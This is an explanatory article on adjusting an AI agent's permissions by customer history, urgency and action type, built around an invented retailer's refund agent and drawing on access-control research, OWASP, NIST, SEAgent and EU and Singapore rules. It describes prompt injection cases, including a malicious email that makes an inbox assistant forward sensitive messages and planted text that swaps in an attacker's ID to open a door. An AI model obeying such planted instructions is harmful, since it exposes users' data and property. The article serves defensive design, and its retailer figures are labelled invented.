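# Contextual autonomy in deployed AI agents: adjusting permissions by customer history, urgency and domain

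## What contextual autonomy means

Contextual autonomy means adjusting how much an AI agent may do without human approval to suit each request, usually based on who is asking, how urgent the matter is and what kind of action is involved. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as paying a refund or sending an email, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text.

In this invented example, an online retailer's support agent can look up orders, reship goods, pay refunds and change payout details (the card or bank account that receives a refund). On the same morning, two customers each report that a $120 pair of headphones never arrived and ask for their money back. The agent immediately refunds the first, who has held her account for six years and paid for 80 orders. The second opened his account nine days ago and has ordered only the headphones, so the agent tells him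 that a colleague will look at the claim, and a member of staff checks the delivery record before any refund is paid. All figures for this retailer, here and below, are invented.

The retailer is the *deployer*, the organisation that runs the agent and bears the loss when it acts wrongly. A *context signal* is any fact about a request that raises or lowers the agent's autonomy, such as account age, a stated deadline or the type of action. The signals set a *limit*, the largest action the agent may take without review in a given context. Here the limit is $200 for the six-year customer and $20 for the newcomer. A *ceiling* is a limit that no signal can raise. The retailer has set a ceiling of zero on changes to payout details, so both customers would have to wait for a person to review them. *Review* means a person's decision on a proposed action before the agent carries it out, so a supervisor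 reading through yesterday's refunds does not count. A *wrongful request* is one that the retailer should have refused, whether the customer lied or made an honest mistake, such as overlooking a delivered parcel.

The newcomer may well be honest, but the scheme delays him based on a judgement about accounts like his, whose claims go wrong more often.

### Capability, permissions and autonomy

Autonomy is what an agent may do without a person approving the action first. It differs from capability, which is what the agent is able to do, and from permissions, which are what its login credentials let it do in other systems. The retailer's agent might be capable of judging a $2,000 claim, and its credentials might let the payment through, but the retailer still has to decide whether the agent should pay without a person's approval.

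*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates an agent's autonomy from its capability. It argues that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how often an agent must stop and consult someone without changing its model, tools or environment. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which grows with the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

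*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, traces damaging actions by systems that run on large language models (LLMs) to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In its example, a personal assistant has to read a user's inbox to summarise it, but the plugin its developer picked can also send mail. A malicious incoming email tricks the model into forwarding sensitive messages to the attacker. A plugin that could only read mail would have prevented this, as would a read-only login to the mail service or a rule that the user presses "send" on every draft. Only the last of these fixes limits autonomy. If a deployer tightens autonomy but leaves the credentials unchanged, the agent's login still allows the damaging action, and preventing it depends on the approval rule holding every time.

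Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says that edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the magazine attributes the rise to practitioners' sense of the threat, which is weaker evidence than a count of losses would be.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At the next, a *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any of its tasks. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works, but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when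 it lacks a password or needs sign-off for a consequential action. At the highest level, the user is an *observer*, who can read the agent's log and shut it off in an emergency.

The scale needs some adjusting to fit the retailer. The essay defines the user as whoever issues the request, and in its examples that person also supervises the work. In customer support, the customer issues the request and the retailer's staff do the approving, and the two may want opposite things. If staff are treated as the user, the same agent works at the approver level when the newcomer asks for $120 and close to the observer level when the six-year customer asks for the same amount.

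The essay's own policy proposal is more static. A third party would issue an "autonomy certificate" that fixes the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. The two ideas could be combined, with contextual rules adjusting the agent's level within the certificate's limit. Either way, the essay warns that if a user can unlock an approver-level agent's risky action with one simple approval, the agent is about as risky as one that never asks for approval.

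### Whose history

"History" can mean a customer's record with a company, a user's experience with an agent, or the agent's record of past actions. Any of these can be a reason to loosen control. The six-year customer got her refund because of her own record with the retailer.

Most of the data concern users' experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI company's study of its own products, analysed millions of interactions, including many with the coding agent Claude Code, and found that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users give it more freedom than that. This finding does not support limits that rise with the age of a customer's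 account, because the users in the study had learned about the agent, whereas the retailer has to learn about the customer. The retailer also bears the loss if it trusts a customer too far, while the damage from trusting a coding agent too far falls largely on the user's own work.

The agent's own record matters because agents and their surroundings change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that static permissions suit agents badly because a dependency may degrade, a security control may fail, or the agent may meet conditions that its evaluation didn't cover. It proposes that an agent keep its authority only while current evidence justifies it. If the retailer's agent starts misreading a delivery firm's new tracking codes, the retailer has reason to lower the limit for every customer, including those with good histories.

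### Where the idea comes from

Specialists in access control, the field concerned with who may do what on a computer system, were working on permissions that depend on context before language models could use tools. They call one early version risk-adaptable access control, or RAdAC. *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the official definitions. The shortest describes a policy that "takes into account operational need, risk, and heuristics".

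McGraw's *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* sets out the concept for military secrets. Conventional rules check whether a reader holds the right clearance and has a "need to know", and refuse if either is missing. McGraw's complaint is that such rules ignore the cost of refusing. A commander whose troops are under fire may have good reason to share a secret with someone who lacks the clearance, and the rules leave no room for that judgement. The proposed system works in steps:

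1. It estimates the security risk of the request from the people, the equipment and the surroundings involved.
2. It compares the estimate with the risk that the policy tolerates.
3. If the risk is acceptable, it grants access, unless the policy also demands proof of need.
4. If the risk is too high, it checks whether the policy lets need override that sort of risk under present conditions. If so, it assesses the need, and a supervisor may have to vouch for it.
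5. It stores the decision and the reasons, so that later decisions and the policy itself can improve.

Conditions can also restrict access, as when a cyberattack tightens the rules for everyone. McGraw's main contribution is to treat need as a reason to grant access, whereas "need to know" had served to restrict it. In the retailer's case, a customer's urgency is likewise a reason to grant access. However, the paper only proposes a concept and lists unsolved problems, including how to calculate the risk at all.

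Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, tried to do exactly that. They worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, and they defined risk as expected damage:

risk = (probability of damage) × (value of damage)

Two boundaries divide the scale. Below the soft boundary the system allows access, and above the hard boundary it refuses. In between it allows access with precautions such as closer auditing, and charges the user for the risk beyond the soft boundary. The charge comes out of a personal risk budget, much as a purchase uses up credit on a card. The organisation first decides how much expected damage it will accept in total and then divides that sum among its staff, so that a run of individually reasonable exceptions cannot add up to more than the cap. (The prototype, part of an IBM data-analysis system called System S, was stricter and deducted the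 whole risk of each approved query.)

The probability is the hard part. For the chance that a reader gives in to temptation and leaks a document, Cheng and colleagues used a "temptation index":

TI = a^(o − s) / (m − o)

Here *o* is the document's sensitivity level and *s* the reader's clearance level. The constant *a*, greater than 1, governs how steeply temptation climbs as the document outranks the reader, and *m* is a level of sensitivity at which machines should no longer make the decision. An S-shaped curve turns the index into a probability:

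P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(TI − mid)))

The constant *mid* is the index at which the probability reaches one half, and *k* sets the slope. With the paper's example values (a = 10, m = 11, k = 1, mid = 3), the probability of a leak for a level-5 document is about 6 per cent if the reader has level-5 clearance and 21 per cent at level 4. At level 3, a leak is almost certain. Most of the room for judgement is therefore close to the old rules' cutoff, and the paper would allow calculated risks there. A separate term covers accidental disclosure.

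Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities are guesses. They argue that every access rule is a guess about the future and that theirs is at least explicit. They claim that their prototype is feasible, which does not show that an organisation would lose less by using it.

The basic formula also applies to refunds. Suppose that one in a hundred claims from long-standing customers is wrongful, and one in ten from newcomers. A $120 refund then has an expected loss of $1.20 for a long-standing customer and $12 for a newcomer. A retailer that tolerates up to $2 of expected loss on any unreviewed refund would set the limits given above, $200 for long-standing customers and $20 for newcomers.

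*Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's August 2020 guidance on securing an organisation's networks, supplies the term *policy engine* for the component that grants or refuses access. For an AI agent, the term means software outside the agent that permits each action the agent proposes, refuses it or sends it for review. NIST distinguishes criteria-based engines, which grant a request only if it meets every condition on a list, from score-based engines, which combine weighted evidence into a single confidence level and compare it with a threshold. If the level is below the threshold, the engine can refuse the request or grant reduced privileges.

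NIST also distinguishes singular evaluation, which takes each request by itself, from contextual evaluation, which also considers the subject's recent history. An engine can score every request without considering earlier ones. In NIST's example, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly asks for more than 100. Each request is within the officer's role, so a singular engine may not detect anything unusual, while a contextual one can raise an alert. At the retailer, the newcomer might claim $20 six times in a week. Each claim is within his limit, but he ends up with the same $120. Only a contextual engine can cap his *unreviewed exposure*, the total one customer can obtain over a period without review.

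NIST prefers contextual evaluation where the infrastructure allows it, though it notes some drawbacks. Unusual behaviour can trigger *step-up verification*, an extra proof of identity before a riskier action, but people who constantly face it for ordinary behaviour will find the system hard to use. NIST also expects an initial tuning phase in which the system refuses legitimate requests because its thresholds are badly set.

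### What language models change

In these older designs, the evidence comes mostly from sources the requester cannot alter, such as clearance registers, device checks, access logs and a supervisor's word. A language-model agent, however, feeds the customer's text into the same model that picks the tool and fills in the amount, and the inbox example shows how an outsider's text can steer the agent. If the newcomer writes that he has shopped at the store for years, his sentence and the entry in the account database both reach the model as text. OWASP recommends that downstream systems check authorisation, so that the model does not make the final decision on which actions go through.

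Accountability changes too. The risk budget in Fuzzy Multi-Level Security is for employees, whose managers can compare the risk they took with the results they delivered, and reward them or adjust their credit. A retailer can adopt the budget for customers, but it lacks the incentives that would make them use it prudently, because customers have no manager and, as NIST notes, organisations are limited in the policies they can apply to registered customers. The agent can't make up for this, since *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that software does not respond to career or reputational incentives as human decision-makers do.

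### The case against fixed permissions, and an objection

Fixed permissions err towards either needless review or excessive freedom, and changing the limit only trades one for the other. If the limit is $20 for everybody, the six-year customer waits for a refund that the retailer almost certainly owes her, and staff spend their time approving claims like hers. Raising it to $200 lets anyone who opens an account take $200 before a person reviews the claim. Cheng and colleagues described the same problem in national security organisations, where either rigid rules kept necessary information from people, or managers gave near-blanket access and lost track of the risk.

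Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises the survey as finding that commercial systems often make users choose between burdensome manual approvals and permission decisions by a language model, with limited transparency. Constant prompts cause approval fatigue. Too few prompts cause problems even when every customer is honest, because less oversight leaves an agent more room to misread what people want, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes. Fixed rules also handle differences in context poorly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier research on usable security, that the same action can be acceptable in one context and unacceptable in another.

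One objection to contextual autonomy is that it gives people a reason to manipulate any signal that raises a limit. Under a flat $20 limit, nobody gains by having an old account. If an old account allows another $180 per unreviewed refund, a fraudster has a reason to buy, steal or patiently build one. If urgency also raises the limit, a customer in no hurry has a reason to invent a deadline. Even a genuine good record doesn't prove good intent. Cheng and colleagues remark that people with high clearances are behind most leaks of classified information. This supports the point, but less strongly than it seems to, because people without clearance seldom have anything to leak.

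The objection's strength depends on the signal. Someone can present a six-year history of paid orders only by spending six years and real money building it or by using a stolen password, but anyone can claim urgency in a sentence. A designer therefore has to know each signal's *provenance* (where it comes from and who could have altered it), as well as how closely it tracks wrongful requests. The type of action is the hardest signal for a customer to fake, because the policy engine can read it directly from what the agent proposes to do. For example, the engine can identify a change of payout details regardless of the reason the customer gives.

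## Setting limits by domain and type of action

A contextual scheme can start by rating the agent's actions, because the deployer can do this before it knows anything about the people who will request them. The first step is to list every action that the agent's tools and credentials allow, including those nobody expects it to use. For the inbox assistant in OWASP's example, the list would include sending mail, although the assistant's job was only to read it.

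The deployer then rates each action on four things. Size of harm is the most harm that one wrongful action could do. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the consequences, which is often harder than undoing the action itself. Reach covers harm to anyone other than the deployer and the customer making the request. Speed of detection is how soon someone would notice a mistake, which has to happen before anyone can reverse it.

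The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a similar list. It covers how much error the domain tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and how easily someone could reverse a change. The framework notes that a change can become hard to reverse by triggering obligations elsewhere, such as a contract or a sale.

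For the retailer's agent, the ratings might look like this (they are invented, like the retailer):

| Action | Size of harm | Reversible? | Reach beyond the customer | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Little money, but exposes an address and purchases | No | Another customer, if the agent opens the wrong record | Long, perhaps never |
| Reship goods | Price of the goods | Sometimes, if staff can stop the parcel | None | Days |
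| Pay a refund | Amount paid | Rarely, once the money has arrived | None | Days to weeks |
| Change payout details | Every later refund on the account | The entry, yes; money already sent, rarely | The real account holder, if an impostor asked | Weeks, until the account holder misses a refund |

Changing payout details should get the highest risk rating because it redirects later payments and the victim may not find out for weeks. A rating based only on the sum involved would put it near the bottom, since the change itself moves no money. Looking up an order is safe enough to leave unreviewed if the agent can open only orders from the account the customer has logged in to.

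In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored every type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer's involvement, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

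Dayos put password resets in the lowest tier because it considered them fully reversible, which seems doubtful. The IT team can reset a password again, but it can't undo anything an impostor read in the meantime. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it is better evidence that a company can build such tiers than that Dayos put each action in the right one.

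### Ceilings before adjustments

The retailer sets a ceiling of $1,000 on unreviewed refunds (another invented figure). Reshipped goods count against it at full price, because otherwise a customer could get around the ceiling by asking for a replacement. The ceiling for payout details stays at zero, and the retailer adds a rule that they never change without step-up verification, an extra identity check that the customer must pass before the request reaches a reviewer. Without that check, the reviewer would have little evidence beyond a plausible message and an account number.

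The reason to fix ceilings before any adjustment is that adjustments depend on estimates. With the retailer's tolerance of $2 of expected loss, the limit for any group of customers is:

limit = $2 / (probability that a claim is wrongful)

This gives the familiar limits of $200 and $20. If the retailer's data suggested a rate of one in 10,000 for its very best customers, the formula would let the agent pay them $20,000 without review. But if their true rate were one in a hundred, the expected loss on a refund of that size would be $200, a hundred times what the retailer meant to tolerate. The ceiling would reduce that loss to $10. The formula sets the highest limits where the estimate is least reliable, because it takes tens of thousands of past claims to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from a somewhat higher one. The ceiling applies once the estimated rate drops below one in 500.

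A ceiling also needs no customer data, so the retailer can use it from the first day. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, is likewise starting with limits. It is installing software that enforces policy while agents run, and will enable its higher levels of autonomy only afterwards.

Where a limit is enforced matters as much as how strict it is. IMDA advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits, such as an access control that stops the agent from calling a tool, to a prompt that tells the agent not to call it. Where a limit is less reliable, it recommends extra monitoring or human review. An executive at the invoicing software firm Basware takes the same position in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*. In his example, an agent that processes invoices may need to read a supplier's record, but the finance system should stop it from changing the supplier's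 bank details. This is a vendor's opinion, offered without data, but the retailer made the same judgement about payout details in a different line of business.

The $1,000 ceiling applies to one refund at a time, so the retailer still needs its cap on unreviewed exposure.

### Labelling tools

Four actions are easy to rate by hand, but a company whose agents use hundreds of tools needs something more systematic. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, propose a framework called SEAgent. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent, whatever the agent has concluded about the task. Each tool gets five labels:

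- *Object* is what the tool acts on: the local system, an external service or a physical device.
- *Action* is read, write or execute. Writing changes stored data, while executing sets something in motion, such as a message or a payment.
- *Sensitivity* is low, moderate or high. High means possible irreversible harm, financial loss or danger to someone's safety.
- *Integrity* describes the tool's output, which is either trusted or unfiltered. Unfiltered output may contain instructions that an attacker has planted.
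- *Privacy* also describes the output, as general or personal.

As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has flowed between users, agents, tools and databases. Each policy specifies a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it, and a response: allow, deny or ask the user. One policy in the paper blocks any path on which unfiltered output from an external tool leads to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops an agent from emailing anything after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Two more keep unverified agents and unverified databases from triggering any tool above low sensitivity.

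The policies check which tool the agent calls and mostly ignore its arguments, the details the model fills in, such as a name or an amount. Ji and colleagues chose this because an attacker may be able to influence the arguments. In one of their demonstrations, a homeowner tells an agent to let her daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. Text planted in the message substitutes the attacker's ID. The agent calls the right tools in the right order but lets the attacker in.

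The researchers tested SEAgent against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 74 tools for office work, banking, Slack and travel, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an undefended agent (51.39 per cent in banking) and never against SEAgent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, let through 0.82 per cent overall. SEAgent also stopped every attack on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. The researchers added attacks to InjecAgent that plant instructions in a reference database, and IsolateGPT failed against 43 to 55 per cent of these when the poisoned text reached its planning component.

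How much SEAgent disrupts legitimate work is less clear. On a reworked version of API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks, it raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools, and wrongly flagged only two of those that needed three or more (5.13 per cent). In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. With SEAgent's memory component switched on, average correctness was 68.29 per cent, against 72.97 per cent for the undefended agent. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but on two-tool tasks it was much larger, 50.00 against 74.39 per cent.

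The bigger reservation for the retailer is that these benchmarks test outsiders who plant text for an agent to find, while the retailer worries mostly about its own customers. Ji and colleagues handle malicious users by keeping each user's data and history separate from everyone else's, and ran no further experiments on such users. Separation would stop the newcomer from reaching the six-year customer's account, but not from lying about his own parcel.

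The policies would also need some adapting. The retailer's agent checks a delivery firm's tracking page before it pays a refund. If that page is labeled "unfiltered", the first policy blocks every refund that depends on it, for the same reason that Wikipedia caused the two false alarms. If it is labeled "trusted", anyone who can insert text into the page can bypass the policy. Instead, the tracking tool should return only a status code, which leaves no room for instructions.

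The labels also cannot express the $1,000 ceiling. Refunds, reshipments and payout changes are all labeled highly sensitive, and a $20 refund gets the same label as a $2,000 one. The published rule language can compare labels and match arguments against text patterns, but it has no "greater than" operator. The policy engine therefore has to check the amount separately. This is safe even if a customer manipulates the amount, because one refund still cannot exceed $1,000.

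Two of SEAgent's defaults would weaken a ceiling. First, it allows any action that no policy matches, so a newly added tool might run unchecked. The retailer should instead refuse anything not on its list. Second, when a policy requires the user's approval, the user can choose to always allow that pattern of action. A reviewer who approves one change of payout details shouldn't be able to approve all future ones with the same click.

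The zero per cent results also depend on how the tools are labelled. Ji and colleagues had a language model and human annotators label the InjecAgent tools independently, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 1.00 for the object label but 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five labels. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate because it could lead to phishing sites. Sensitivity is the label most closely related to the size of harm, so it is the one a person most needs to check.

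### The same action in different domains

How much harm an action can do also depends on the domain. Consider an agent that overwrites one field in a record:

- In software development, version control keeps the old text and an engineer can restore it in seconds. Once the change is live, the same edit can take down a service.
- In customer service, a wrong delivery address sends one parcel astray.
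- In payments, a wrong account number sends money to a stranger, who may not return it.
- In medical records, a doctor may prescribe a drug because an allergy has vanished from the file. Restoring the entry afterwards does not help the patient.

The risk of letting an agent read files also depends on the domain. An agent that opens the wrong source file in its own company's code has probably done no harm, but one that opens the wrong patient's file has already disclosed private information.

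However, a single limit for a whole domain would be too crude, and it is more sensible to set limits for each type of action within it. Bank of Singapore, whose parent OCBC supplied another of IMDA's case studies, uses agents to help establish where a client's wealth came from. The agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff validate and approve the result. Private banking has little tolerance for error, so the bank lets agents do a good deal of reading and drafting but make no decisions. A hospital could likewise let an agent answer questions about visiting hours while a clinician approves every change to a prescription.

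### What official rules require

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act governs human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

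- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has produced
- intervene, or stop it safely.

None of this creates a general duty to approve each action in advance. The closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

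These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, gives 2 August 2028 for the other group, AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Annex III covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and a shop's refund agent does not obviously belong there.

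Singapore's framework is guidance, and it gets closer to individual actions. IMDA says that organisations should define checkpoints that need human approval, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, and anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
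- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A refund ceiling seems compatible with IMDA's document, although IMDA doesn't say how high the ceiling should be. Taken literally, the second item would require a person to approve every refund, including the $120 that the six-year customer received at once. But in the same document, IMDA describes, as one normal arrangement, an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount", and accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers could be required to write a justification before approving or rejecting.

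The EU rule requires oversight of a whole system because of its purpose, while Singapore's checkpoints apply to steps within a system. A European lender whose agent is high-risk because it assesses borrowers' creditworthiness may therefore still have to work out for itself which of the agent's actions should wait for human approval.

### Deciding which domain a request belongs to

Limits by domain work only if the policy engine correctly identifies the domain of each request. The six-year customer, for example, might write about her missing headphones and then ask for the refund to go to a new card because her old one has expired. That moves her request from customer service into payments.

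A classifier could assign the domain by reading the conversation. It would probably label this one "missing parcel", which is a fair summary of the conversation but the wrong domain for her new card. If the payments rule depends on the classifier, the card goes through under customer-service limits. Small error rates also add up. If 500 customers a month ask to change their payout details and the classifier mistakes 2 per cent of those requests for delivery queries (both figures are invented), ten changes a month would go through without the identity check. Requests worded to mislead the classifier could add to that number.

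The retailer can instead assign the domain by the tool the agent calls and the record it touches. The payments rule then applies as soon as the agent proposes to change payout details. The customer can still get her $120 back on the old card, and only the change of card needs review. Someone may mislabel a tool, but the retailer has only four and can check each label once, whereas a classifier makes a new judgement about every conversation.

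Inferring the domain from the tool's name works best with narrow tools. If the retailer had a single "update account" tool for both delivery addresses and payout details, the engine would also have to check which field was changing. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to classify. IMDA notes that they can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser, so the engine can infer almost nothing about the domain from the label "browser". IMDA suggests building agents around functional boundaries, for example by separating the IT helpdesk from staff self-service for HR, so that the choice of agent largely determines the domain.

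Which record an agent opens can matter more than which tool it uses. Looking up an order for headphones is routine, but if the retailer also sold blood glucose meters, looking up an order for one would reveal something about the customer's health. The retailer would then need to label its product categories as well as its tools.

Some actions are harmless alone but harmful in sequence, such as reading a personal file and then sending an email. SEAgent can catch these sequences because its policies cover whole paths in its graph. It clears the graph after each round of a conversation to avoid false alarms. A language model then selects the earlier messages and results relevant to the new request. Each item returns with a record of its source, which restores the connection in the graph. If the model overlooks an item, the agent doesn't see it either, so the task may suffer but the information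 doesn't bypass the policies.

Checking the text of a conversation is still useful because an agent can cause harm without using a tool. For example, a customer might ask the retailer's agent whether a food supplement is safe to take with her heart medication. The agent can answer without calling a tool, so only the wording shows that the conversation has become medical. The retailer can use a text classifier to detect this, provided that the classifier can only tighten limits and that the strictest limit applies when domains overlap. A false alarm then takes some staff time and delays the customer. If the classifier misses a medical question, the existing limits on refunds and payout details still apply, but the tool labels would not stop the agent from giving bad advice about the supplement.

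## Adjusting limits by customer history

Ceilings and domain rules apply equally to all customers. Below the ceiling, the retailer can set different limits for different customers, but so far those limits depend on a $2 tolerance for expected loss, which the retailer picked arbitrarily. It can justify a limit better by comparing what a review costs with what it saves.

### When a review pays for itself

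The comparison needs four quantities:

- *c*, the cost of one review, which is mostly staff time
- *p*, the probability that a claim from this group of customers is wrongful
- *q*, the share of wrongful claims that reviewers catch
- *A*, the amount claimed.

If the agent pays without review, the expected loss is pA. With a review, the retailer spends c and still loses p(1 − q)A on average, because reviewers miss some wrongful claims. Review is therefore cheaper when

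c + p(1 − q)A < pA

which simplifies to pqA > c. The limit is the amount at which the two sides are equal:

limit = c / (pq)

Suppose the retailer has investigated a large sample of old claims. It had guessed that 10 per cent of claims from new accounts and 1 per cent from established accounts were wrongful, but the rates in the sample are 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A review costs $6 and catches three quarters of wrongful claims. These figures are also invented, and they replace the earlier ones from here on. The limit for new accounts is then 6 / (0.04 × 0.75) = $200. For established accounts it would be 6 / (0.005 × 0.75) = $1,600, but the ceiling reduces it to $1,000.

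The newcomer with the missing headphones now gets his $120 immediately. Reviewing his claim costs $6 and saves $3.60 on average, so the retailer was wasting money by making him wait, even though claims from new accounts are eight times as likely to be wrongful.

The product pq is the chance that a review catches a wrongful claim, so the limit is also the cost of all the reviews it takes to catch one:

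| | New accounts | Established accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 4% | 0.5% |
| Reviews needed to catch one | about 33 | about 267 |
| Cost of those reviews | $200 | $1,600 |
| Limit after the ceiling | $200 | $1,000 |

When an established customer claims $1,200, the ceiling requires a review that costs $6 and saves $4.50 on average, so the retailer loses $1.50. In return, the retailer gets some protection against a bad estimate of p. If the sample contained 1,000 claims from established accounts and five were wrongful, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, which would put the limit between roughly $670 and $4,000. For new accounts, 40 wrongful claims in 1,000 would give a narrower range of about $150 to $270.

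### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the retailer loses the full amount of every wrongful refund. If it could later recover half the money, both limits would double before the ceiling is applied. If an impostor collects the refund, the retailer may also have to pay the real customer, which would make the loss larger than A. The formula also leaves out the business lost when honest customers resent the wait. If each review costs an average of $2 in future business, c rises to $8 and the limit for new accounts rises to about $267.

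It also assumes that requests are independent. Five claims of $190 from one new account in a week probably result from one person's decision. If the first was a lie, the chance that the second is also a lie is far above 4 per cent. Only the cap on unreviewed exposure covers such a series.

The least safe assumption is that p stays constant once the rule is in force. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026), a paper on abuse of cashback schemes, reviews the research on product returns and concludes that consumers can behave strategically. Customers who work out that the agent pays new accounts up to $200 have a reason to claim $190. If the share of wrongful claims around that amount rises to 8 per cent, reviewing a $190 claim saves $11.40 and costs $6, so the limit is too high. Fraud methods also change regardless of what the retailer does. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*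 (2026), for example, investigates a kind of refund fraud that would rarely appear in old claims data.

Measuring p is awkward because reviewers find only some of the wrongful claims. With q at 0.75, the review records for new accounts would show 3 per cent wrongful when the true rate is 4 per cent. This doesn't affect the limit, which depends only on the product of p and q. But the records don't cover claims that the agent paid without review, so the retailer also has to check a small random sample of those.

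### What a customer's record can show

A fact about a customer is useful to the extent that it is more common among customers making wrongful claims than among those making honest ones. A fact that is equally common in both groups should not change the limit. Suppose, to use an invented ratio, that past chargebacks (card payments reversed by the customer's bank after a dispute) are ten times as common in the first group. A chargeback then multiplies an established customer's odds of a wrongful claim, 0.005/0.995, by ten. The probability rises to about 4.8 per cent, and her limit drops from $1,000 to about $167.

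By this standard, the age of an account is probably the weakest of the usual signals. Someone who opened an account six years ago and never used it has given the retailer almost no evidence. Completed purchases are better evidence, because the customer could have made a false claim on each one and didn't. They still don't prove honesty. A customer who cheats on one order in 50 has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten orders without cheating, and a 20 per cent chance of getting through 80.

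Payment disputes may be a stronger predictor, but few customers have any, and a customer may have been right to dispute a payment. Earlier refunds should be judged against the number of orders. Three refunds are unremarkable for a customer with 80 orders but worth checking for a customer with four. The retailer should also exclude refunds it caused, for instance by packing the wrong item.

Much of the public evidence concerns returned goods, a related but different problem from missing parcels. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A More Profitable Approach to Product Returns* reports an analysis of customer data from a large, high-end US retailer. The researchers found transaction patterns that indicate who is most likely to abuse the returns policy. They call their model highly accurate but "unique to that retailer", since other factors or weights might apply elsewhere. *Refunded but Rewarded*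 mentions two more studies. Ketzenberg and colleagues grouped customers by their tendency to return goods, and Akturk and colleagues modelled customer profiling and product tracking as defences against abuse. There is decent support, then, for treating past transactions as informative, but a retailer can't rely on the weights from another company's model.

A shop may not be able to rely on other retailers' records of a customer. Appriss Retail's *Navigating good vs bad customers for returns fraud prevention in retail* describes one consumer whose returns looked good at two retailers, bad at two others and mixed at a fifth. This is a single example from a company that sells return scoring, but it is some evidence against treating honesty as a fixed trait that a shop can look up.

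The formula needs the retailer's own fraud rate rather than a published one. dotData's *The Paradox of In-Store and Online Retail Return Rate*, another vendor's page, puts return fraud at 15.14 per cent of all US returns, concentrated among customers with repeat returns, past chargebacks and a few other markers. Using 15.14 per cent for p would give every customer a limit of about $53, but the figure covers conduct such as wearing clothes and then returning them, which has little to do with missing headphones.

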